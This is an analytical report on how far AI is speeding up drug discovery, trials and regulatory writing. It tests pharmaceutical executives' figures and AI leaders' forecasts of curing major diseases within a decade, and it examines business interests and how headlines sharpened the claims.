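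The study by Minikel and colleagues supports the first of these hopes. But it measured the value of genetic evidence regardless of how researchers find it, so it does not show how much AI adds.

Companies entering a new field often have to produce the data first. Chris Boerner, chief executive of Bristol Myers Squibb, said in June in Stanford Medicine's *Fireside Chat with Chris Boerner and Euan Ashley* (2026) that the company had been away from brain disease for so long that it lacked data on it. It is working with Daphne Koller's company insitro on drug targets for the nerve disease ALS. Ashley, a Stanford cardiologist, said the project involved 200 cell lines, which scientists alter and photograph on a large scale to see what changes. It is too early to say whether the targets are any good.

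Much of Bristol Myers Squibb's old data is in notebooks and spreadsheets, and Boerner called collecting it "a monumental effort". GSK's chief executive, Luke Miels, said in April that his company buys ready-made AI for jobs like cost control and puts its best AI people on the earliest stage of research.

### Designing molecules

Pfizer's generative model FLOWR uses the three-dimensional shape of a pocket in a target protein to design molecules. It starts with atoms in random positions and adjusts them step by step until they form a molecule that should fit the pocket. Its developers trained it on known structures of small molecules attached to proteins. In their tests, it was up to 70 times as fast as comparable software. This saves computing time, but chemists still have to make and test the molecules, which takes far longer than generating them.

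Bradway gives a figure for more of the process, covering the work of choosing which molecule should go into animal and then human testing. "Let's say we're saving 50%" of the time this once took Amgen, he says, and "let's say" suggests a rough estimate. Narasimhan's figure for Novartis is similar, up to two of the four years of early research. Both are round numbers from chief executives, and Insilico's figures for its own projects also come from the company that did the work.

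### Predicting toxicity

Toxicity models use a compound's structure to estimate how likely it is to harm the liver, disturb the heartbeat or cause some other known problem. Developers train them on compounds whose effects laboratories have already measured. Soriot said AstraZeneca uses AI to remove potential side effects from a molecule while chemists can still change it. For protein drugs, Amgen also looks for features that might provoke an immune reaction or make the drug hard to manufacture. Bradway said such flaws can otherwise appear at the end of a ten-year, $2.5 billion project.

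These models can be useful even if they are often wrong. Suppose 100 of 1,000 compounds are toxic, and a model catches 80 of them but also rejects 180 safe ones. Only 20 of the remaining 740 are toxic, so the toxic share has fallen from 10 percent to under 3 percent. More than two thirds of the rejected compounds were safe, but early in a project chemists can usually replace them cheaply. The same error rate would cost much more just before a phase 3 trial.

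At Bristol Myers Squibb, every small molecule and about 75 percent of large ones now go through a set of AI tests. The software estimates whether the molecule will pass the next stage and suggests changes. Boerner's percentages don't show whether the company's drugs have become safer. The IQVIA Institute found that AI-enabled programmes at small companies did better in phase 1, which is consistent with safer molecules but could also reflect better-known targets.

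### Choosing trials, hospitals and patients

AstraZeneca has built an AI agent that combines clinical and laboratory data to estimate whether a phase 3 trial will succeed. Soriot said the company spends $300 million to $500 million on a trial, so better odds of success would be worth a great deal. ChemDiv quotes him as saying only that the agent helps predict phase 3 success, although ChemDiv wrote in its headline that AI boosts it.

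The difference matters to patients because a company can raise its success rate while producing fewer drugs. Of 100 candidates ready for phase 3, about 55 would pass at Citeline's rate. Suppose an agent correctly rejects 30 of the 45 that would fail, but also rejects 11 that would pass. The company then runs 59 trials and 44 succeed, which raises its success rate from 55 to 75 percent. At $400 million a trial, the cost of each success falls from $727 million to $536 million. But patients get 11 fewer drugs unless the company spends the $16.4 billion it saved on developing others.

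Once a trial is going ahead, AI can suggest where to recruit by comparing the entry requirements with patients' records and each hospital's past performance. Boerner said Bristol Myers Squibb also uses it to spot hospitals that are falling behind. The company has publicly promised to make trials at least 30 percent shorter than they are today, but meeting that target depends partly on the FDA. Boerner wants the agency to accept more "synthetic control arms", in which data on earlier patients replace some or all of the people who would have received a placebo.

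The Mass General Brigham heart failure trial is much better evidence. Help from a language model nearly doubled enrolment, and although this was one trial in one hospital group, the randomised comparison measured the effect directly.

ICON, a company that runs trials for drugmakers, said in July that it would give Claude to 40,200 employees. *Anthropic's new pharma deal targets paperwork, not molecules* (Constantin, 2026) reports Anthropic's claim that slow enrolment delays up to 80 percent of trials. The figure doesn't show how long the delays are or how much AI could shorten them.

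Similar software can help patients without any new drug. Bristol Myers Squibb sells a medicine for hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, a thickening of the heart muscle, and once assumed that only about a quarter of patients had a diagnosis. It has used AI to spot possible cases in examination results for a specialist to check. The company gains customers, and patients may get treatment years earlier.

### Drafting regulatory documents

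Boerner reports the biggest time saving in writing documents. He said teams of hundreds of people at his company used to spend months writing documents that run to hundreds of thousands of pages, and that AI reduced that "from months to weeks to days". He did not say which documents he meant or whether the days include checking. Asked about errors, he said the models work very well but that people will always double- and triple-check the results, because a company has spent billions of dollars by that point.

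In their letter to investors, Anthropic's founders make the stronger claim that clinical reports which once took months now take minutes. This may refer to the Danish drugmaker Novo Nordisk, which Anthropic has often used as an example. Novo Nordisk reportedly used Claude to cut the time it takes to draft clinical study reports from more than ten weeks to ten minutes.

A clinical study report is the full written account of one trial. Writers start from the trial plan, the statistical results and a large set of tables. They describe, in a standard order, who took part, how well the drug worked and what side effects occurred. Much of this work is putting numbers from tables into sentences, so language models suit it well.

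"Minutes" can therefore only mean the time it takes to produce a draft once everything else is ready. Before that, the last patient has to finish treatment, staff have to correct errors in the data, and statisticians have to analyse it. Afterwards, doctors and statisticians have to check the draft, and the FDA has to review the whole application.

If a drug needs three trials in a row and AI removes ten weeks of writing after each, the company saves about seven months, or 4 percent of Yancopoulos's 15 years. The actual saving is probably smaller, because companies usually see the main results and start planning the next trial while the writers are still working. Saving seven months would still help, and medical writers could do other work.

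A share prospectus does not independently confirm such claims. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries the usual notice that no regulator has judged the document's accuracy, although investors can sue a company over false statements. The time saving reported in *Anthropic’s Claude slashes pharmaceutical document review times by 89%* (Udinmwen, 2026) comes from a test on four records, which is too few to establish how much time AI saves on document review in general.

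### Reviewing safety reports

Once a drug is on sale, doctors and patients send its maker reports of possible side effects. Staff have to work out what happened, remove duplicates and look for patterns. A language model can read the reports and summarise them for staff to check. Boshoff says Pfizer uses AI to summarise thousands of safety reports from the 140 countries where it sells drugs, according to Newsroom America. Those figures don't measure how often the AI leaves out something important, which matters because a rare side effect may first appear in only a handful of reports.

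Boerner gave an example from a drug still in trials. As it moved from phase 1 to phase 2, Bristol Myers Squibb slightly changed how it made the drug, and a safety problem then became more common. Employees had already gathered the relevant data and built AI tools to search it, and within a week they identified the manufacturing change as the likely cause. Boerner estimated that this would otherwise have taken months. In this one case, AI may have shortened a delay in human testing.

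### What the companies' figures measure

| Company | Figure | Type of figure | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amgen | 50% less time to select a molecule | Rough estimate | Its own earlier pace |
| Novartis | Up to two years saved in early research | Estimate | A usual four years |
| Bristol Myers Squibb | All small and about 75% of large molecules screened with AI | Count of use | No comparison |
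| Bristol Myers Squibb | Regulatory writing done in days | Chief executive's account | Months before AI |
| Bristol Myers Squibb | At least 30% less time for trials | Target | Current trials |
| AstraZeneca | Half the time to develop a manufacturing process | Target | Current practice |
| Pfizer | Twice as many drugs successfully tested in late-stage trials | Target | Current number |

Bristol Myers Squibb also does not know what its AI is worth overall. An investor at Stanford asked Boerner what return the company had earned on its AI spending, and he declined to answer. He said even the spending is hard to count, because 34,000 employees have AI tools and many start their own projects. It is also hard to value a drug programme that AI may have rescued. He has a team working on the problem, but said that in many respects the company was still at the "invest and hope stage".

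### The survey of 637 scientists

Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, studied scientists in general. The researchers, mostly from Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain, analysed about 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini and listed more than 2,600 specialised AI models. Scientists mostly used language models for analysis, coding and writing, and specialised models, the kind Ricks favours, for predictions in their own field.

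The scientists said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average, and that they put most of that time back into research. Someone who can do 40 hours of work in 33 could do about 21 percent more in a 40-hour week. But the time saved is based on the scientists' own estimates of how long the work would have taken without AI. They were also drawn from online panels, and Hall points out in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that these may include too many frequent AI users.

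Among scientists who save time with AI, 89 percent spend more than a tenth of the saved time checking its output, and 46 percent spend more than a quarter. If the seven hours saved do not already allow for this, a scientist who spends a quarter of them on checking could do about 15 percent more work, not 21 percent. Scientists in health and the life sciences spend the largest share on checking, according to *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026). Unlike a mathematician checking a proof, a biologist may need to run an experiment to check AI output.

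About 41 percent of the scientists said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25 percent said it had shrunk. About 44 percent said that over the past two years their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage of research, such as experiments or data collection. So for many of them, AI seems to produce ideas faster than they can test them.

If a laboratory has 12 ideas a year and can test ten, its backlog grows by two a year. If AI doubles its ideas to 24, the backlog grows by 14 a year, but the laboratory still tests only ten. It will make more discoveries only if AI also helps it choose better ideas to test. Codreanu told Gamble that the study did not examine the quality of the untested hypotheses, though he suspects many are worth considering. He is optimistic that AI can help rank them.

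Some evidence suggests that AI pushes these choices in an unhelpful direction. About half the scientists said it encouraged safer projects in their own work, though most also reported broader and more ambitious research agendas. Safe projects may well succeed more often, but curing diseases like Alzheimer's will probably require companies to take risks on unproven targets.

Two other AI companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, have studied their own users. Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) covers about 207,000 research sessions. According to Business Science Daily's *AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026), scientists used Claude most for work it already did well, not for the problems they considered hardest. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026), a study of 1,819 academics who use ChatGPT, found that reading and writing made up over half of the average scientist's use.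 Google, Anthropic and OpenAI all have a commercial interest in reporting large gains from AI, which makes the limits they found more believable.

OpenAI also reported that about 98 percent of the 250 scientists who answered its survey expected AI to speed up discovery in their field (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Survey Finds 97.6% of Respondents Expect AI to Speed Discovery*, 2026). This forecast does not show that discovery has already become faster.

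### Whether the gains could add up

Based on the executives' figures, AI could make drug development much faster. Suppose AI halved the seven years of work before trials, which goes further than Bradway's estimate, and the 30 percent cut that Bristol Myers Squibb is targeting applied to all seven years of trials. With a year for review, Yancopoulos's 15 years would fall to 9.4 years (3.5 + 4.9 + 1). A project that started in January 2027 could then reach patients in spring 2036, just before Amodei's deadline. But all the savings would have to be available from the start, and the project would have to succeed at the first attempt.

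Companies would also need far more successes. If the whole industry met Pfizer's target of doubling late-stage successes, the number of new active substances would rise from 79 in 2025 to roughly 160 a year.

Small gains can also build on one another. Suppose medical progress speeds up by the same percentage, g, every year. Measured in years of progress at today's pace, the total after ten years is:

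progress = (1 + g) + (1 + g)² + … + (1 + g)¹⁰

| Yearly increase in pace | Progress in ten years | Pace in the tenth year |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 12 years' worth | 1.5 times today's |
| 7% | 15 years' worth | 2 times |
| 28% | 49 years' worth | 12 times |
| 40% | 98 years' worth | 29 times |

An increase of 4 percent a year roughly matches Narasimhan's forecast that development will become one and a half times as fast within a decade. Even if the pace doubled over the decade, it would produce only 15 years' worth of progress. To reach the lower end of Amodei's forecast, 50 years of progress in ten, the pace would have to rise by about 28 percent every year. The drugmakers' figures don't suggest a rise that fast, so continued gains at the present rate would fall short of his forecast.

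Amodei, however, does not expect steady gains. His forecast depends on powerful AI that runs the research itself, and figures from people using today's tools cannot rule that out. Codreanu and colleagues discuss a similar possibility, that AI could produce new methods of invention. Each new method would make later discoveries easier, so the gains could get larger each year.

Time savings also don't measure everything AI might contribute, such as finding treatments that could matter far more to patients than faster paperwork. When someone at Stanford asked Boerner about Amodei's forecast, he said nobody knows where the technology will go, but that it would lead to medicines people could not otherwise have discovered. Doctors now divide lung cancer into hundreds of subtypes, and he thought AI could show that a drug his company had abandoned works in one of them.

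It would still have to go through a trial, and the survey suggests that many scientists already get stuck at testing. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) calls the validation of AI-generated ideas the biggest question for policymakers and science funders. Powerful AI would presumably generate many more such ideas, so it would need a much faster way to test them. James Zou, a Stanford data scientist who has built virtual laboratories run by AI, told Hall that automated laboratories are so far mostly limited to some chemistry experiments, and that animal experiments are much harder to automate.

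## Business interests on both sides and how the press drew the divide

In his November headline, Shrivastav described the dispute as "Big Tech's Promise Meets Pharma Scepticism". This is roughly right about the ten-year deadline, which AI leaders set and none of the drug executives who replied accepted. But it is a poor description of the two industries, which invest in each other, buy from each other and share a director.

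### What each side stands to gain

Anthropic had the most obvious interest. Its shares began trading nine days after it released the video in which Amodei said four diseases would become relics. Anthropic (2026) reports that investors paid about $93.5 billion for shares at $83 each and seven technology companies bought another $26 billion worth privately. The IPO was the largest ever, according to ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026).

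About $2 billion of this went to existing shareholders and the rest to Anthropic, before fees. If hopes for medicine raised the share price by 1 percent, they brought the company almost $1.2 billion. Nobody can tell from the price whether those hopes raised it. Investors had other reasons to buy, since Anthropic also told them that its revenue had grown more than twelvefold in a year, to $17 billion in the third quarter.

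The biotech executive Rami Elghandour said that making such a claim in an IPO pitch reeked "of desperation", according to TechSpot's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei uses IPO pitch to promise AI will eliminate cancer* (2026). But Amodei had published his forecast two years earlier, so he did not invent it to sell these shares. The sale might explain why he stated it more boldly in the video than in his essay, but AI leaders make similar claims without an IPO to promote. A week before the video, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, predicted significant progress in treating disease within 12 to 18 months and said AI could eventually make death a choice.

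Anthropic also hopes to earn money from medicine directly. Experts told CBS News that drug discovery could be lucrative for the company (*Anthropic is betting AI can help conquer disease and generate big bucks*, 2026). Anthropic sells Claude to drugmakers and says it has started its own drug programmes, some for rare childhood forms of muscular dystrophy. It is therefore both a supplier to the drug industry and a possible competitor.

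The drugmakers' interest is less obvious. Much of their value lies in experienced scientists and the ability to run large trials and deal with regulators. If investors believed that AI would soon make this expertise unnecessary, they might pay less for drug companies' shares. But executives also have to convince investors that their companies are not falling behind in AI. The view that AI is useful but will bring gradual change helps them do both. They may also have sincerely reached that view from using AI.

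Each side also tends to see the main obstacle in the area where it has the most to offer. The technology publication Core Memory argues that AI companies cannot take over trials, manufacturing or distribution, and are pursuing the part of drug development that happens in software. Amodei, whose company sells AI, says medicine mostly lacks intelligence, while Ricks, whose company knows how to run human trials, says it mostly lacks proof from those trials. Self-interest may explain these views, but people also know the most about the problems they work on every day.

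### Ties between the two industries

*Anthropic adds Novartis CEO Vas Narasimhan to its board* (Das, 2026) reports that Narasimhan became the first drug executive on Anthropic's board in April 2026. A trust whose members have no financial stake in the company appointed him. Anthropic says he is still a director of PhRMA, the American drug industry's trade association, which he once chaired.

As head of Novartis, he has the same reasons for caution as other drug executives, but as a director of Anthropic he had no obvious reason to contradict its chief executive in the *Financial Times* four days after the company's shares began trading. His criticism is therefore somewhat more credible than it would be if he had only a drug company's interests to defend. He had not turned against AI, and his forecast of faster drug development fits his statement in April that AI was speeding up work on some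 of the hardest problems in science.

Bristol Myers Squibb is one of the six research partners that Anthropic named in October. That month the drugmaker also led a $237 million investment in Pathos AI, which makes software for developing cancer drugs, Dogum reports. It has its own chapter in the 42-minute roadshow video, which therefore contained both the disputed prediction and a drugmaker's endorsement.

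金融界 says that Novo Nordisk and Sanofi also have partnerships with OpenAI or Anthropic, without saying which company works with which. Novo Nordisk uses Claude to draft trial reports. Sanofi announced a project with OpenAI and the drug developer Formation Bio in 2024.

In January 2026 Ricks's company, Eli Lilly, and the chipmaker Nvidia announced that they would invest up to $1 billion over five years in AI drug discovery and robotics. That is an average of at most $200 million a year between them, compared with the about $11 billion Lilly spent on research in 2024. Lilly also bought shares in Insilico, the developer of rentosertib, when that company went public in December 2025.

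In January 2024, Lilly and Novartis hired Hassabis's company, Isomorphic Labs, to find drugs for them. BioWorld valued Lilly's deal at $1.75 billion and Novartis's at $1.24 billion. But the drugmakers paid only $82.5 million up front, less than 3 percent of the total, and owe the rest only if the work reaches agreed milestones. Novartis expanded its deal in 2025, according to *Inside Big Pharma and VC's big bet on AI* (Lichtenberg, 2026), and Isomorphic Labs announced a collaboration with Johnson & Johnson in January 2026. Contracts like these let drugmakers profit if AI works without risking much money, which is what one would expect from executives who think AI is promising but unproven.

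AI companies are meanwhile buying their way into drug development. Dogum lists three purchases in 2026:

- In April Anthropic bought Coefficient Bio, a start-up working in secret, reportedly for about $400 million in shares.
- In October it disclosed that it had bought Mithril Medicine, a one-person company working on muscular dystrophy, whose projects became Anthropic's first drug programmes.
- Also in October, OpenAI announced that it was buying Orchestra Bio, for an undisclosed sum.

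Reuters' *Anthropic Quietly Sets Up Biology Lab As It Ramps AI Drug Program* (2026) reported in September that Anthropic's biology work had already moved beyond computers. To bring a drug to patients, the company will have to take it through the same trials as any drugmaker.

Vertex has no comparable tie to a large AI company in these reports, but it has advertised for a senior scientist to build "AI co-scientists" and speed up the use of AI agents in drug discovery. So the company sees some use for AI, even though its chairman, Leiden, called Amodei's forecast "complete BS".

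Some technology companies will profit whichever side is right. Google bought Anthropic shares in the private sale, and its parent, Alphabet, has invested in Isomorphic. Nvidia also bought Anthropic shares and is Lilly's partner.

### The money going in

Venture capital and private equity firms invested $8.4 billion in AI drug discovery in 2025, up from about $4 billion in 2023, according to McKinsey figures reported by 金融界. The total for 2026 will probably be much higher. On 17 November, Isomorphic Labs (2026) announced that it had raised $5 billion from investors including Alphabet, Sequoia Capital and Britain's Sovereign AI Fund. It had also raised $2.1 billion in May, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Isomorphic Labs raises $5bn for AI drug design as first trials approach* (2026), bringing its 2026 total to $7.1 billion, about 85 percent of McKinsey's figure for the whole field in 2025.

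The money is concentrated. The four other funding rounds that Dogum lists between September and November total $683 million, less than a seventh of Isomorphic's latest round.

Isomorphic's three announced funding rounds total $7.7 billion. That would pay for about 11 medicines at RAND's estimate of $708 million per new drug, or one at the $6.1 billion that Schuhmacher and colleagues calculated for large companies. Neither number is nearly enough to cure most diseases, though Isomorphic could earn more by selling successful drugs, and its AI might make development cheaper.

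Isomorphic's investors could do well even if the ten-year forecast is wrong and nearly all of today's diseases still exist in 2036, because a single very successful drug can bring in more than $10 billion a year. Their investment shows that they expect AI to produce some valuable drugs, which most of the drug executives also expect.

### People with less at stake

The Information opens its article "Why Scientists See AI Leaders as False Prophets" with an interview with Topol, who hardly fits that headline. He was delighted when Hassabis endorsed his book *Super Agers*. If this connection biased him, it should have made him kinder to the AI leaders' predictions, yet he called Amodei's goal impossible in November.

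Topol agrees with the drugmakers about the deadline, but he also agrees with the AI companies that AI will do a great deal for health. TechSpot found similar views among other medical experts, some of whom thought AI could play an important part in fighting cancer and Alzheimer's but saw no chance of a complete cure within ten years because trials take so long.

People outside the drug industry also reject the deadline, so the industry's interests cannot be the only reason for rejecting it. But this agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of these critics rely on the same fact, the length of human trials. If Amodei is right that very effective drugs can get through trials in about a year, the critics who rely on trial length are all wrong.

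People outside both industries can have interests too. Marcus has built much of his public reputation on criticising AI companies, and a dramatic failure by Anthropic would help that reputation.

People inside the companies do not always take the expected side. Max Jaderberg, Isomorphic's president, told *Fortune* that applying the company's software to real laboratory work was "humbling". Fiona Marshall, who runs biomedical research at Novartis, said AI could eventually cut five years from the average time for drug discovery, though nobody could skip safety trials in people. Narasimhan, her chief executive, later forecast a saving of four years across the whole of development. He also puts early research at only four years, so Marshall must have been counting more of the process as discovery than he does.

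### How headlines changed the claims

Many of the November reports quoted the speakers accurately in the text but sharpened their claims in the headline or the summary beneath it.

| Wording in the headline or summary | What the speaker said or wrote | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| TechSpot: Amodei uses his IPO pitch "to promise" that AI will eliminate cancer | Cancer will be a relic "in, I think, less than a decade" | A prediction became a promise |
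| Constantin: Anthropic's founders "say cures are within reach" | "If managed well", AI "could" bring cures within reach | A possible future became the present |
| Stenlund: AI will not cure cancer within a decade | Narasimhan: it probably will not within five to ten years | "Probably" disappeared |
| 东方财富网: drug executives collectively cool the story that AI cures disease | Soriot: it might be a little premature to say AI will cure cancer | Three separate opinions became a joint position |

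The Swedish headline also left out Narasimhan's forecast that average development time will fall by a third, which is arguably the bigger news for patients. The Israeli site ynet went further. The headline of קאהאן (2026), *מנכ"ל ענקית התרופות מצנן את ההתלהבות*, puts the flat statement that AI will not cure cancer within a decade in quotation marks, as if Narasimhan had used those words. The Chinese headline does not indicate that Soriot's company uses AI widely.

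At least one change made the dispute sound milder. Shrivastav wrote in the summary that technology leaders believe AI "could help eliminate" the diseases, a weaker claim than Amodei made in the video.

The most widely read version was probably a post on X by an account called NIK, which shared the video and said Amodei predicted the four diseases "will be cured in less than 10 years". The post had 2.45 million views when Marcus reproduced it, about 28 times as many as Ricks's reply. Amodei had actually said "relics of the past", which could also describe diseases eliminated by prevention, as smallpox was. Topol was replying to NIK's paraphrase when he wrote that "curing all these diseases" in ten years was impossible, while Ricks was replying to Tirrell, who had quoted Amodei exactly. Topol would very likely have objected to Amodei's own words too, since preventing all four diseases by 2036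 looks no easier than curing them.

### How much an interest should count

A simple rule from probability shows why an interest is a reason to check a claim but does not refute it:

new odds = old odds × (chance the speaker says it if it is true ÷ chance the speaker says it if it is false)

Suppose a reader gives Amodei's forecast a 10 percent chance of being right. If Amodei would be equally likely to make the forecast in an IPO video whether it was true or false, the reader should stay at 10 percent. If he would be twice as likely to make it when it was true, the odds double from 1:9 to 2:9, and the reader should move up to about 18 percent. His business interest may mean the forecast provides no evidence, but the reader should go below 10 percent only if Amodei is more likely to make the forecast when it is false.

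The same rule applies to the drug executives. If Leiden would have dismissed the forecast whether or not it was sound, his dismissal alone isn't evidence against it. Narasimhan's seat on Anthropic's board makes it more likely that he meant what he said, but he could still be wrong.

The rule applies only to how far to trust a speaker's word. Amodei's shares have no bearing on whether his argument about strong drugs and short trials is sound, and anyone can look up how long it took to approve Gleevec. A speaker's interest matters much more when outsiders cannot see the evidence, and readers then have the most reason to ask for the underlying data. Leiden has not published the details of Vertex's experience with some 50 AI companies, and Novartis has not explained publicly how it arrived at 5 percent. Outsiders also cannot see the evidence for the claim in the Anthropic founders' letter that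 trial reports now take minutes instead of months.
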